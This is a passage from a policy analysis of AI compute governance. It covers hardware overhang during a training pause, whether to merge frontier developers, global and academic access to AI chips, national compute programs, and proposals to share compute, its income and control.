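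Outsiders need permission more than chips to run tests like this. The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed could use the developer's hardware, but the developer would then control much of what they saw. Claims about how training affects a model are harder to check this way, because a proper test may require training and comparing several versions.

### Hardware overhang

A pause in training could itself be dangerous if factories kept making chips. The chips would pile up, and once the pause ended, developers could use them to train models much more capable than any before. This unused potential is called hardware overhang.

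Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for three years while the world's computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, or about 12-fold in total (2.3³). If the first large run after the freeze uses the same share of the world's computing power for the same length of time as before, it uses about 12 times as much compute. At 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, that adds 6.5 × ln 12, or about 16 points. This equals the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, but the increase would come in one step, without intermediate models from which people could have learned what goes wrong.

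Better software would add to the jump. The table assumes that research makes training three times as efficient each year unless governments stop that research too.

| What continues during the three-year pause | Growth in effective training compute | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and software research | about 330× | 38 points |
| Software research only | 27× | 21 points |
| Chip production only | 12× | 16 points |
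| Neither | none | 0 points |

Concentrated ownership could make the jump larger. A frontier run normally uses about 2.5% of the world's capacity, but Google owns about a quarter of that capacity. If Google used 10% of the world's capacity for its first run after the pause, four times the usual share, the jump would grow by another 9 points.

Supporters of a pause can answer that governments could limit chip production too. Since so few factories make advanced chips, this would probably be easier to enforce than a limit on research. But hospitals and businesses that only want to run existing models would also get fewer chips. The table shows that limiting chip production would still leave more than half of the jump in place if software research continued.

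A pause could still be worthwhile even if the full jump followed. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, or 64- to 125-fold over three years. A 12-fold increase would leave developers well behind that trend, and safety researchers would have had three more years to prepare. The pause would do harm if those years produced little useful safety work and the sudden jump then caught everyone unprepared.

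### One project or several

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Reckless competition between developers and extreme centralization of power were both among the five risks the experts thought would do the most harm within five years. These ratings are only opinions, but they show why merging the leading developers is a difficult choice, because it might reduce the first risk by increasing the second.

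Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines that choice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any thinking work a person can. Developers would have less reason to rush if they all worked on one project. But competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products. Regulation could slow a race between several companies, so merging them isn't the only remedy.

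The effect on China is harder to predict. A merged project would have more compute, which might give the United States a longer lead and more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan.

The five largest developers together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, that advantage equals about 14 months of software progress. Forethought warns that a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If this halved the project's rate of software progress, it would lose the advantage in a little over two years.

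Merging AI projects involves a similar trade-off in security. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance a year of losing its weights to a thief, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project is safer if its own chance is below 23%. It would have more money and government help to protect itself, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought thinks merging is more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

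The argument against merging is mainly that it would concentrate power. Customers of a single project would have no competing supplier, and the project would work so closely with the government that neither could easily restrain the other. Fewer people would have both the skill and the motive to find hidden loyalties in its models, which would make a coup easier. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good for this reason, though it calls the question very uncertain.

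Some designs fall between the two. A central project could train the basic models and test their safety, while competing companies adapted them and sold access. Or several companies could continue to train models but need a central body's approval for a much more capable one. The first design would reduce the race to train models and keep competition for customers, but a fault in a basic model could affect every company's products.

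Forethought disputes the prediction that rising costs will leave only one AI developer anyway, which some people give as a reason to support merging. It argues that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. It adds that antitrust law discourages a monopoly.

### When each side is right

Fewer holders make AI safer if the main danger is that a capable model reaches people who would misuse it, or that developers become careless because they are racing each other. The few holders must also be able to protect their model weights and sites better than a larger group could, and outsiders must be able to inspect their work. Rival governments must either accept the arrangement or be too far behind to respond.

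Having fewer holders makes AI more dangerous if the holders themselves are the main threat, or if one fault could stop essential services. The same is true if a rival is tempted to attack a few exposed clusters, or rushes because the holders are ahead.

These conditions can favor having few chip factories but several developers. Having few factories helps inspectors count chips and would help governments limit production during a pause. Several developers can check each other's claims and give customers a choice of models, even if all their chips come from TSMC.

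A merger of developers is harder to justify because it is hard to reverse. If courts, legislators or rivals can't stop the merged project when it breaks its rules, compliance depends on the goodwill of the people running it. The means of stopping it would have to exist before the merger, since afterward the project might be powerful enough to block them.

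## Who gets access to compute, and what they can do with it

Most people will only ever use AI hardware remotely, however many companies own it. People can own chips, rent them, or buy answers from a provider such as OpenAI. Those who own or rent chips can also run an open-weight model, which is already trained and which nobody can take back.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the user can build | What the user can inspect | What stays private | What the user can lose overnight |
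|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | Anything the chips have time for | Their own machines and models | Everything, if the data never leave the building | Electricity, or the chips if a government seizes them |
| Renting chips | The same, within their budget | Their own models, but not the landlord's machines | Only what the landlord can't or won't look at | All the capacity |
| Running an open-weight model | Adapted versions of the model | The weights, but often not the training data | Depends on whose chips run it | Rented chips, but not the model |
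| Buying answers | Products that use the provider's model | Only the answers | Little, since every question goes to the provider | The whole service |

Suppose a hospital wants AI to summarize patient records. If it pays a provider to run the model, it can start the same day, but every record goes to the provider. Doctors can check the summaries but can't look inside the model to find out why it left something out. The provider might also replace the model with one that makes different mistakes. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own chips, the records stay in the building and the model changes only when the hospital chooses to change it. But the hospital needs staff who can run the model, and the model will probably be some months behind the best ones available.

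A hospital that rents chips can encrypt its stored files and hold the keys itself, a safeguard that S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* calls crucial. But ordinary software has to decrypt a record before a chip can process it. The cloud provider can also end the service, as Microsoft did to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. A hospital that owns its chips has more time to adjust, because a chipmaker that refuses to sell it newer chips can't switch off the ones it already has.

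Most organizations rent AI chips because they don't need them all day. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, roughly the same as renting one for 5,600 hours at $5.60 an hour. A company that used the chip around the clock would spend that much on rent in under eight months. One that used it a tenth of the time would take more than six years, and by then the chip would be well out of date. Owners also have to pay for electricity and staff.

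### Where cloud companies keep their AI chips

Public clouds rent computing power to anyone who can pay. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, asked which countries have AI chips in their public clouds, who owns the data centers, and who supplies the chips. They studied three American, three Chinese and three European cloud companies. According to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, they went through the companies' customer websites at the end of 2024 and recorded which chips customers could rent in each place.

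They found 225 "cloud regions" (groups of linked data centers in one area), of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The 132 were in 33 countries (the Times says 32). Of these countries, 24 had some chips suitable for training, and the other nine had chips suitable only for inference. The European Union had 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

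Ownership was much more concentrated. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, including 63 abroad, while Chinese companies ran 39 and European companies 6. Outside China, even Chinese companies mostly used Nvidia chips.

An earlier census, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), sorted countries into three groups by the chips that six cloud companies had there in October 2023. "Compute North" countries had chips suitable for training, "Compute South" countries had only older chips better suited to running models, and "Compute Desert" countries had none. The North had 17 countries and territories and the South had 13, which left most countries in the Desert. The groups don't follow wealth closely. India was in the North, Switzerland and Taiwan were in the South, and Norway and the United Arab Emirates were in the Desert.

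The number of countries with training chips rose from 17 to 24 between the two studies, but some of that increase may come from adding three cloud companies to the later study. Chile, Argentina and Peru had old chips in 2023 but are not on the later list, either because the chips were gone or because the researchers no longer counted them.

Both studies count a region with a hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The United States had 20% of the regions with AI chips at the end of 2024. But *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates that the country had 67% of the power capacity of the AI data centers identified that year, 9.2 of 13.8 gigawatts. Counting regions shows whether developers can rent AI chips in their own country, while power capacity better indicates how much computing a country hosts. Brookings' *How to bridge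 the global AI divide* puts Africa and Latin America together at 3% of the world's AI compute.

The OECD has since automated the census. Its *AI compute* describes software that queries each cloud company's systems and sorts chips into four tiers by whether they can train, adapt or run models. The software covers smaller areas than a cloud region but still doesn't count the chips.

The number of cloud regions is still growing. Six large companies, a different group from those in the census, opened 15 in 2025, bringing their total to 238 (S&P Global, 2026). Several of the new regions were in middle-income countries, including Mexico, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, but a new region doesn't necessarily have AI chips.

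### Universities and start-ups

Academics have worried about unequal access to compute since at least 2020, when Ahmed and Wahed described a "de-democratisation" of AI research. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues argued that the gap threatened academics' contribution to the field and their ability to scrutinize what companies do. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews both arguments.

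A research group with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need almost 500 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with twice as many chips, it would need almost 250 years. Such a group has to study small models, look for more efficient methods or examine how open-weight models work internally instead.

Cloud companies let some researchers use their chips for free. Marciniak worries that this help steers research toward topics that suit the company's products and makes results harder for others to reproduce. Researchers might also hesitate to criticize a company whose chips they need. These dangers are plausible, but Marciniak's review doesn't measure how often they occur.

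The gap between universities may be as large as the one between universities and companies. One AI institute at Harvard has more computing power than all African-owned facilities in Africa combined, according to a survey of supercomputers cited in the Times article. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* found that high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers. Scientists designed most of those machines for work other than AI, so the figure is only a rough guide to who has computing power for AI.

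Start-ups can raise money more easily than universities, but they compete for chips with companies that reserve them years in advance. The World Bank says start-ups that need to train models have little choice but to work with the large cloud companies, which often sell competing AI. A cloud region may also have very few of the chips it advertises. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that some regions could serve only a limited number of customers or train only small models. When chips are scarce, as in 2026, start-ups without long contracts are probably among the first that can't get them.

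Even so, the shortage hasn't closed the market to newcomers. OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) show that the number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 by April 2026, while the number of text models available rose from 22 to 453. But few of the 47 developers could afford a frontier training run, and the figures leave out start-ups that gave up.

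### Whether a lack of local chips holds countries back

Countries without AI chips often have low incomes, unreliable electricity and few engineers. They would have fewer opportunities in AI even if the location of chips made no difference. Companies also put chips where opportunities already exist. Microsoft chooses sites largely by market demand, electricity and skilled labor, according to its president, Brad Smith.

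Trade figures suggest that a lack of local chips isn't the main problem, because poor countries don't make up for it by renting much computing power from abroad. High-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, while lower-middle-income countries bought 2% and low-income countries almost none. These figures are only a rough guide to AI, since they cover all cloud services and leave out very small trade flows. But they fit the other barriers the World Bank lists, including high prices, poor internet connections, small markets and a shortage of specialists.

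Electricity can matter more than any of these, because a clinic without power can't use a data center, whether it is nearby or abroad. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa.

Distance from data centers does hurt some users. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a question sent to a data center 6,500 kilometers away takes at least 65 milliseconds to get there and back. That hardly matters for a written answer that takes several seconds, but it can matter for live speech or controlling a robot. Moving large files is a bigger problem, since a terabyte of training data takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a model for African languages, rents chips outside Africa. Its staff fit their work into the morning, when most American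 programmers are asleep and transfers are faster.

Nicolás Wolovick, a computer science professor in Argentina, says his best students regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can get AI chips. But they can also earn more there, so a new cluster would probably keep only some of them at home. A better test of a cluster's effect would compare similar universities before and after some of them got clusters.

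Local chips probably help most in places that already have reliable electricity, engineers and paying customers. Qhala could use a nearby cluster right away. In a town with daily blackouts, the money for a cluster would probably do more good if it were spent on the power grid.

### The price of a subscription

A chatbot subscription priced at $20 a month in every country costs $240 a year. In the United States, that is about 0.3% of annual output per person, which is about $85,000.

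The World Bank's figures give a rough comparison with Sub-Saharan Africa. The United States has 27% of the world's output and 4% of its people, and Sub-Saharan Africa has 2% of the output and 16% of the people. Output per person is therefore

(27 ÷ 4) ÷ (2 ÷ 16) = 54

times as high in the United States. Average income in Sub-Saharan Africa comes to about $1,600, and the subscription takes 15% of it. The average hides large differences, and a programmer in Nairobi earns far more than a farmer. But for most people in the region, a price that Americans hardly notice would be a major expense.

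Businesses in poor countries also save less by using AI. An American company that pays $5 for AI to do a $75 engineering job saves $70. In a country where an engineer charges $10 for the same job, a company saves $5.

Falling prices could change this quickly. One estimate is that the compute needed for a given quality of answer falls 3.2-fold a year. If prices fell as fast, a subscription of today's quality would take 0.3% of the average African income in about three and a half years. By then, $20 would buy Americans something much better, so the change would do more for a student in Lagos who wants a good explanation of calculus than for a company in Lagos that has to compete with one in Chicago.

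### What a host country gains and pays

In October 2023, Malaysia's only public cloud region with AI chips offered no chip newer than a 2017 model. American and Chinese companies have since built data centers there to serve customers across Asia, and Microsoft opened a cloud region in 2025. Malaysia is therefore a good example of what a middle-income country can and can't gain from hosting foreign companies' chips.

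Supporters of data centers promise jobs and taxes. The World Bank cites figures from a technology industry group in Northern Virginia, the region with the most data centers in the world. By the group's count, data centers created nearly 15,000 direct jobs in Virginia in 2018, or more than 45,000 counting those at suppliers and those supported by workers' spending, and paid $600 million in state and local taxes. Malaysia is unlikely to match this soon, because Virginia built its industry over many years. The industry group also has an interest in making the figures look good.

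The host country also receives only part of the money spent on a data center. A one-gigawatt site might cost $29 billion, but much of that pays for chips and other equipment from abroad. If a tenth of the total went to Malaysian builders and suppliers, they would receive $2.9 billion, and most of their work would end when the site opened. Tax exemptions, which governments often offer to attract data centers, would also reduce the benefit to Malaysia after that.

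At full power, the same site would use 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as about 900,000 American homes. Someone has to pay for the power plants and lines that supply it. Marciniak reports that Ohio introduced special tariffs so that data centers would bear more of the financial risk, and that shortages of grid capacity have delayed new housing in London. Singapore paused data center construction for a time to protect its grid, which probably helped Malaysia because developers could build there instead.

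A host country's bargaining power over a data center changes as the project goes ahead. Before construction, a cloud company can make Malaysia compete with Thailand or Indonesia for the project, which limits how much tax or local hiring Malaysia can demand. Afterward the company can't move the building or its grid connection, so the government can ask for more. But the company can refuse to replace the chips when they wear out, and the site would then lose most of its value within several years. Malaysia can probably bargain best when companies are competing for a scarce grid connection.

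US policy also weakens Malaysia's bargaining position. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (May 2025) described easing the Biden administration's chip rules, which would have capped Malaysia's access, as good news for the country. Since November 2026, Malaysia has faced new license rules instead. It can't simply turn to China either, since even Chinese cloud companies abroad have relied mainly on Nvidia's chips.

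Hosting a data center doesn't guarantee that local people can use it. If a foreign tenant has rented every chip in a building in Johor, a start-up next door has to find computing power elsewhere. The government could require that some capacity be reserved for local users as a condition of the permit, but it would have to do so while the company still needed something from it.

### Cheap access and dependence

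Optimists think it doesn't much matter where the chips are. Most countries import cars and medicines, and they can import AI too. Prices are falling, many companies sell models, and open-weight models cost nothing to download. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the age of AI* argues that no country is self-sufficient in AI, and that countries that fail to adopt it at scale risk losing some of their sovereignty to those that do. On this view, a government that spends its budget on a national cluster instead of teaching people to use AI may be making a mistake.

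Critics reply that a supplier can cut off a remote service at any time, but can't take back a car it has sold. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares relying on foreign AI to running an air force with planes bought abroad and airfields borrowed from another country. The planes fly well until that country closes the airfields. The comparison is useful, but it is part of a conceptual model without data.

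The dependence is more serious when the user can't easily switch providers. Marciniak thinks people's rights are most at risk when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can review them. A Brazilian bank that loses access to one model can probably move to another company's within weeks. The country as a whole has fewer choices, because several of the alternatives are American and a single order from Washington could affect all of those. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud exports.

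National data centers solve only part of this problem because they still rely on American technology, as CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* points out. The "sovereign AI" packages that American companies sell abroad can even deepen reliance on the seller, according to a Stanford study reported by CIO Dive. For instance, OpenAI's package may give a country better access to frontier models without giving it more control over the underlying systems.

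A country can protect basic services much more cheaply by keeping an open-weight model and enough chips to run it. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a government's rules for AI matter little in a crisis if the government has no fallback. The reserve could be small. If 100,000 doctors and officials each sent 20 messages a day, at 4,000 tokens a message, they would use 8 billion tokens a day. An H100 can process between 35 million and 207 million tokens a day if the model needs as much compute per token as GPT-5 probably did. The country would therefore need between about 40 and 230 H100s, which would cost $1.2 million to $7.2 million, and perhaps three times as many to handle busy hours.

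A reserve like this would be enough in 2026, when most offices could still work without AI, though more slowly. It would be far too small for a country that had handed much of its work to AI. At Epoch AI's median of 15 digital workers per H100, replacing the work of five million people would take about 330,000 chips and cost roughly $10 billion.

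## Proposals for sharing compute and its proceeds

Proposals to share the benefits of AI hardware have different effects depending on whether they share the chips, the income or the control. A student with free access to a public cluster can train a small model but earns nothing when Nvidia's profits rise. Norwegians own a little of Nvidia through the state's oil fund, but that doesn't give them chips to use. Neither arrangement lets people stop a cloud company from dropping a customer.

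Four questions help compare these proposals. Does the proposal give people bargaining power they would keep if its sponsor changed its mind? Does it spread dangerous abilities? Who could block it or use it for their own benefit? Would it still work if chips stopped being scarce?

### Sharing the chips

#### The United States

In 2023 a federal task force asked Congress to commit $2.6 billion to a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers computing power they couldn't afford. The pilot that began in January 2024 ran instead on agencies' existing budgets and companies' donations, according to AIP, a physics institute. One donor, the cloud company Voltage Park, gave a million hours on H100 chips (Brooks 2025), equivalent to running about 114 of them continuously for a year.

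CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute* estimated the pilot's hardware at roughly 5,000 H100s. Projects could use it for about 3.3 million hours, some counted per chip and some per server, for a total of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough compute to train GPT-3.5 once, but not enough to train GPT-4.

The pilot has supported more than 800 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, though that number doesn't show how much of the research would have happened anyway. The pilot still has no permanent status. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a center to run it. The award is worth up to $35 million over five years and can't be spent on hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF has also promised $100 million for up to ten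 regional hubs, but that money is for coordination and training, and NSF expects partners to contribute the computing power.

#### India

India has many more chips than NAIRR but has struggled to get people to use them. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program budgeted at 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion). Private companies supply the GPUs, and the government subsidizes their use. By March 2026 the companies had supplied 38,231 GPUs at about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Of the 190 projects approved by then, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small companies, and 27 to academics.

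Reports disagree about how many of the chips were in use. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted 15,114 in use by just over 300 users in February. A month later, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put the share in use at only a fifth, and attributed this to slow deployment, slow approvals and users' lack of money.

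By August the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That is enough to run about 1,060 GPUs for a year, or 15,114 GPUs for 26 days. The 15,114 figure probably includes chips set aside for other purposes, such as the 20 national models the mission supports, or chips that were reserved but idle.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that an official admitted in October that there was "not enough uptake". The government now plans to let the suppliers sell spare capacity to customers anywhere. It will also buy five years of computing time in advance on its next 10,000 GPUs, which moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to taxpayers.

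The closest thing to an evaluation is a March 2026 report by a committee of the Parliament of India. It said the ministry had spent 2.6 billion rupees in nine months of a year for which it had originally budgeted 20 billion. Including the previous year, the mission had used less than 3% of its money. Low spending is partly by design, because the suppliers buy the chips. The committee worried about hardware costs, electricity and water, but didn't assess what users had achieved.

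#### The European Union

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are large computing clusters rather than chip factories. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU would provide up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to raise €20 billion from investors. Eighteen member states would buy computing time together. Bidding closed on 12 November and awards are due in early 2027, so the program had delivered no chips by late 2026. A site may take 18 months to start after the contract is signed.

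The EU has committed much less than the €30 billion headline figure suggests. In the first phase, four projects can get €100 million each and three can get €200 million each, a total of €1 billion. Another €4 billion would follow in a second phase, and national governments would match both sums. Stan (2026) makes the same criticism in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* and adds that the chips will still be American.

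The finished sites would be large, though. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that four sites must end up with at least three times as many chips as Europe's most powerful existing "AI factory", and three sites with at least four times as many. If the benchmark is Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, the combined minimum for the seven sites would be 24 times that, or about 576,000 chips.

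| Program | Chips in late 2026 | Compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | about 5,000 H100e | 0.3% |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,231 GPUs | about 2%, if each counts as one H100e |
| EU gigafactories | none | about 80% when finished, at 2.5 H100e per chip |

By the time the European sites open, OpenAI will probably have several times as many chips as it had in 2025. If world sales keep growing as they have, the seven sites together would hold only about 1% of the world's chips at the end of 2027.

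#### What a small public stock is good for

Critics can say that programs this small don't change who has power, and that much of the money goes to companies that are already powerful. When a government buys Nvidia's chips, about two-thirds of the price is Nvidia's operating profit. The US government can also refuse to license the next generation of chips for export.

That is right if the aim is to compete with OpenAI. But a few dozen H100s can thoroughly test a finished model in under two weeks, so even NAIRR's 5,000 could support more than a hundred such tests at once. For independent testing, NAIRR would do better to own some hardware than to rely on donations from companies its users may want to criticize.

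India's advisers disagree about whether to spread the chips thinly. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh quotes Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY, who would concentrate them on a few deserving developers because scale matters so much at the frontier. The 38,231 GPUs belong to more than a dozen companies. If they all matched an H100 and sat in one cluster, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 76 days. The sanctioned hours, divided among 237 projects, work out to about four and a half GPUs for a year per project, which suits people adapting open-weight models. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, warns that a first-come rule would favor institutions that are already good at writing proposals.

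### Sharing the income

#### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing power. People could use, sell or donate their share, for instance to cancer research.

If a tenth of the roughly 50 million H100e in the world at the end of 2026 were shared among 8.2 billion people, each would get 0.0006 of an H100. With a model like GPT-5, that is enough for 21,000 to 126,000 tokens a day, or 5 to 30 ordinary chatbot messages. Selling this share at $5.60 per H100-hour would bring in about $30 a year, and probably less, since so many sellers would push down the price.

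The best argument for giving people compute instead of money is that a fixed amount of compute keeps its value when wages fall. In the economy based on Restrepo's model, it takes 10 units of compute to do one worker's job, and both the worker and the 10 units earn $200 a day. Someone who owned 10 units could lose their job and still receive $200 a day. In the row with 99,000 units, giving 10 to each of the 100 workers would take only about 1% of the total. But a farmer without electricity can't use their share, and if most people sell theirs, the plan becomes a more complicated way to pay people cash.

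But the holder's power depends on what owning a slice of compute means. If it means having an account with OpenAI, the company still runs the chips and can change the terms, so the holder has little more power than any other customer.

#### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits above a set fraction of the world's economic output. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing, so companies should be asked to sign before anyone knows which of them will earn that much.

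World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a threshold of 1% would be $1.2 trillion. Nvidia's operating profit was about $310 billion a year in late 2026, roughly a quarter of that. If a company later earned $3 trillion in a year and had pledged half of its profit above the threshold, it would owe $900 billion, or about $110 for each person in the world.

A company rich enough to owe this money may also be able to escape the promise. OpenAI's history gives this concern some support. It originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but in 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. Supporters can reply that a contract outsiders can enforce would be harder to undo than a company's own structure. They have a weaker answer to the problem that strong competition may prevent every AI company from earning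 a windfall, even if almost all income goes to the owners of chips and other capital.

#### Taxes on rent and on compute

In theory, taxing a supplier's economic rent doesn't reduce how much it produces. SK Hynix's extra rent from high memory prices was roughly $48 billion in one quarter. At that rate, a 50% tax on it would raise $96 billion a year, or about $1,850 per South Korean.

A government can't easily tell rent from the reward for past risks. SK Hynix lost money in 2023, and if it expects the state to take a share of its profits in good years without sharing its losses in bad ones, it will build fewer factories and prolong the shortage. Norway deals with this in its oil industry by taxing profits at 78% but letting companies deduct investment at once and refunding part of their losses, so the state shares the risk as well as the gain. South Korea could copy this policy only to a limited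 extent, because chip companies can build their next factories abroad, while oil fields can't be moved.

A tax on compute is simpler, because officials can count chips. If the United States kept its 72% share of the world's stock, it would have about 36 million H100e at the end of 2026. A tax of 20 cents an hour on each would raise $63 billion a year, or $185 per American. In the short run owners would bear most of it, since they would rather rent out a chip for slightly less than leave it idle. Later they would build fewer clusters or build them elsewhere, which would raise prices for customers.

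Under a compute tax, a cancer laboratory would also pay the same rate as an advertising company. Governments could exempt public research, but any exemption gives others a reason to relabel their work to qualify.

#### Public shareholdings

In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed that large American companies hand over 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, to a fund that would pay every adult. Similarly, Alaska has sent residents a yearly check from its oil money since 1982.

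If the US government owned 10% of Nvidia, and Nvidia paid out all its after-tax profit of about $260 billion, each American would receive $76 a year. The payment would be small today but could grow much faster than wages. In the Restrepo economy with 1,000 units of compute, a public fund that owned a tenth of them would pay each worker $20 a day, before the cost of replacing old chips. With 99,000 units, it would pay $1,980 a day, nearly ten times the wage.

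| Source of the payment | Assumptions | Per person a year |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute | A tenth of the world's chips, everyone in the world | $30 |
| Windfall clause | One company earns $3 trillion, everyone in the world | $110 |
| Tax on rent | Half of SK Hynix's extra rent, South Koreans only | $1,850 |
| Tax on compute | 20 cents an hour, Americans only | $185 |
| Public shareholding | 10% of Nvidia, Americans only | $76 |

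The South Korean payment is large because one company's rent is divided among a small population. If the same rent were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get $12. National taxes and shareholdings don't benefit people in countries without chip companies unless their governments buy shares abroad, as Norway's does.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies and buys only foreign shares, which limits officials' temptation to favor companies the state partly owns. An American fund could also keep its stakes small, or it could put the shares in citizens' own accounts so that officials couldn't vote them. Voters who receive payments from Nvidia would still have a reason to oppose anything that would reduce those payments.

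### Sharing control

#### Competition law

Competition authorities can block a merger between frontier developers, or stop a chip supplier from favoring customers it has invested in. They can do less about the most concentrated parts of the supply chain. Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl index for use of frontier models at only about 1,150, well below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, while the steps with the highest scores are mostly under foreign or state control. American courts have some authority over foreign companies that sell to Americans, but splitting ASML in two wouldn't create a second group of engineers who know how to build EUV machines.

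Breaking up companies can also raise prices, as Akimitsu notes, drawing on the economist Joseph Spengler. Suppose an hour of AI costs $20 to supply, 80 customers would buy it at that price, and one customer leaves for every extra dollar. A single company that owned both the chips and the model would charge $60 and keep 40 customers. If a court split it into two monopolies, the chip company would charge the model company $60, and the model company would charge customers $80 and keep only 20 of them. A breakup helps only if competitors enter at least one of the two markets.

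Marciniak points out that seemingly competing models may all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, and considers competition law necessary but not enough. Rules that make it easier to change suppliers may do more than breaking up companies. From January 2027, for example, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers.

#### A duty to serve everyone

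Railways and telephone companies have long had to serve any lawful customer on published terms. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed similar rules for the companies that supply AI's infrastructure. Under such rules, a cloud company couldn't take chips back from a customer to triple the price, or refuse a start-up because it competes with the company's own model. This would shift bargaining power to customers while chips are scarce.

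It wouldn't create more chips, however. In a shortage some customers would still have to wait, and a rule of first come, first served would protect whoever signed the earliest and largest contracts. Regulators could reserve part of each cluster for smaller customers, but then they, rather than the cloud company, would decide who gets scarce chips, and large tenants would lobby them.

#### Joint projects among middle powers

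Countries such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands are rich but own few AI chips compared with the United States. Some researchers want them to build a shared cluster, often modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. The EU's joint purchase of computing time is a modest start.

One gigawatt of data centers like OpenAI's has the computing power of roughly 900,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and more with newer chips. A gigawatt costs $29 billion, so ten countries could pay for one with $2.9 billion each. Together they would have about half the computing power OpenAI had in 2025.

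Skeptics expect the members of a shared computing cluster to argue over where to put it and who may use it, while OpenAI moves further ahead. Even if the project never catches up, members that could run good open-weight models on the cluster would be harder to threaten with a loss of access to AI.

The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Together they could ask for a guaranteed supply of American chips in return for continued access to these companies' products. A threat to withhold those products would be hard to carry out, though, because both countries depend on the United States for their security.

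### The four questions

| Proposal | Does it move bargaining power? | Does it spread dangerous ability? | Who could block or capture it? | If chips stop being scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chip programs | A little, mainly for researchers | Slightly | Chip suppliers, and institutions good at applying | Less needed |
| Universal basic compute | Only if people control the chips | Possibly, through resale | The company that runs the chips | The slice loses market value |
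| Windfall clause | No | No | The company that made the promise | May never pay |
| Tax on rent | Toward the taxing state | No | Companies that can move | Raises little |
| Tax on compute | Toward the taxing state | No | Data center owners, through exemptions | Still works, at a lower rate |
| Public shareholdings | Yes, if citizens hold the shares | No | Politicians who control the fund | Still works |
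| Competition law | Some, for customers | Slightly, if more developers reach the frontier | Courts, and governments that want national champions | Still useful against dominant models |
| Duty to serve | Yes, for tenants | Yes, without checks on customers | Large tenants | Hardly needed |
| Joint projects | Yes, for member states | Yes, among the members | The United States, and the host country | Cheaper, but gives less leverage |

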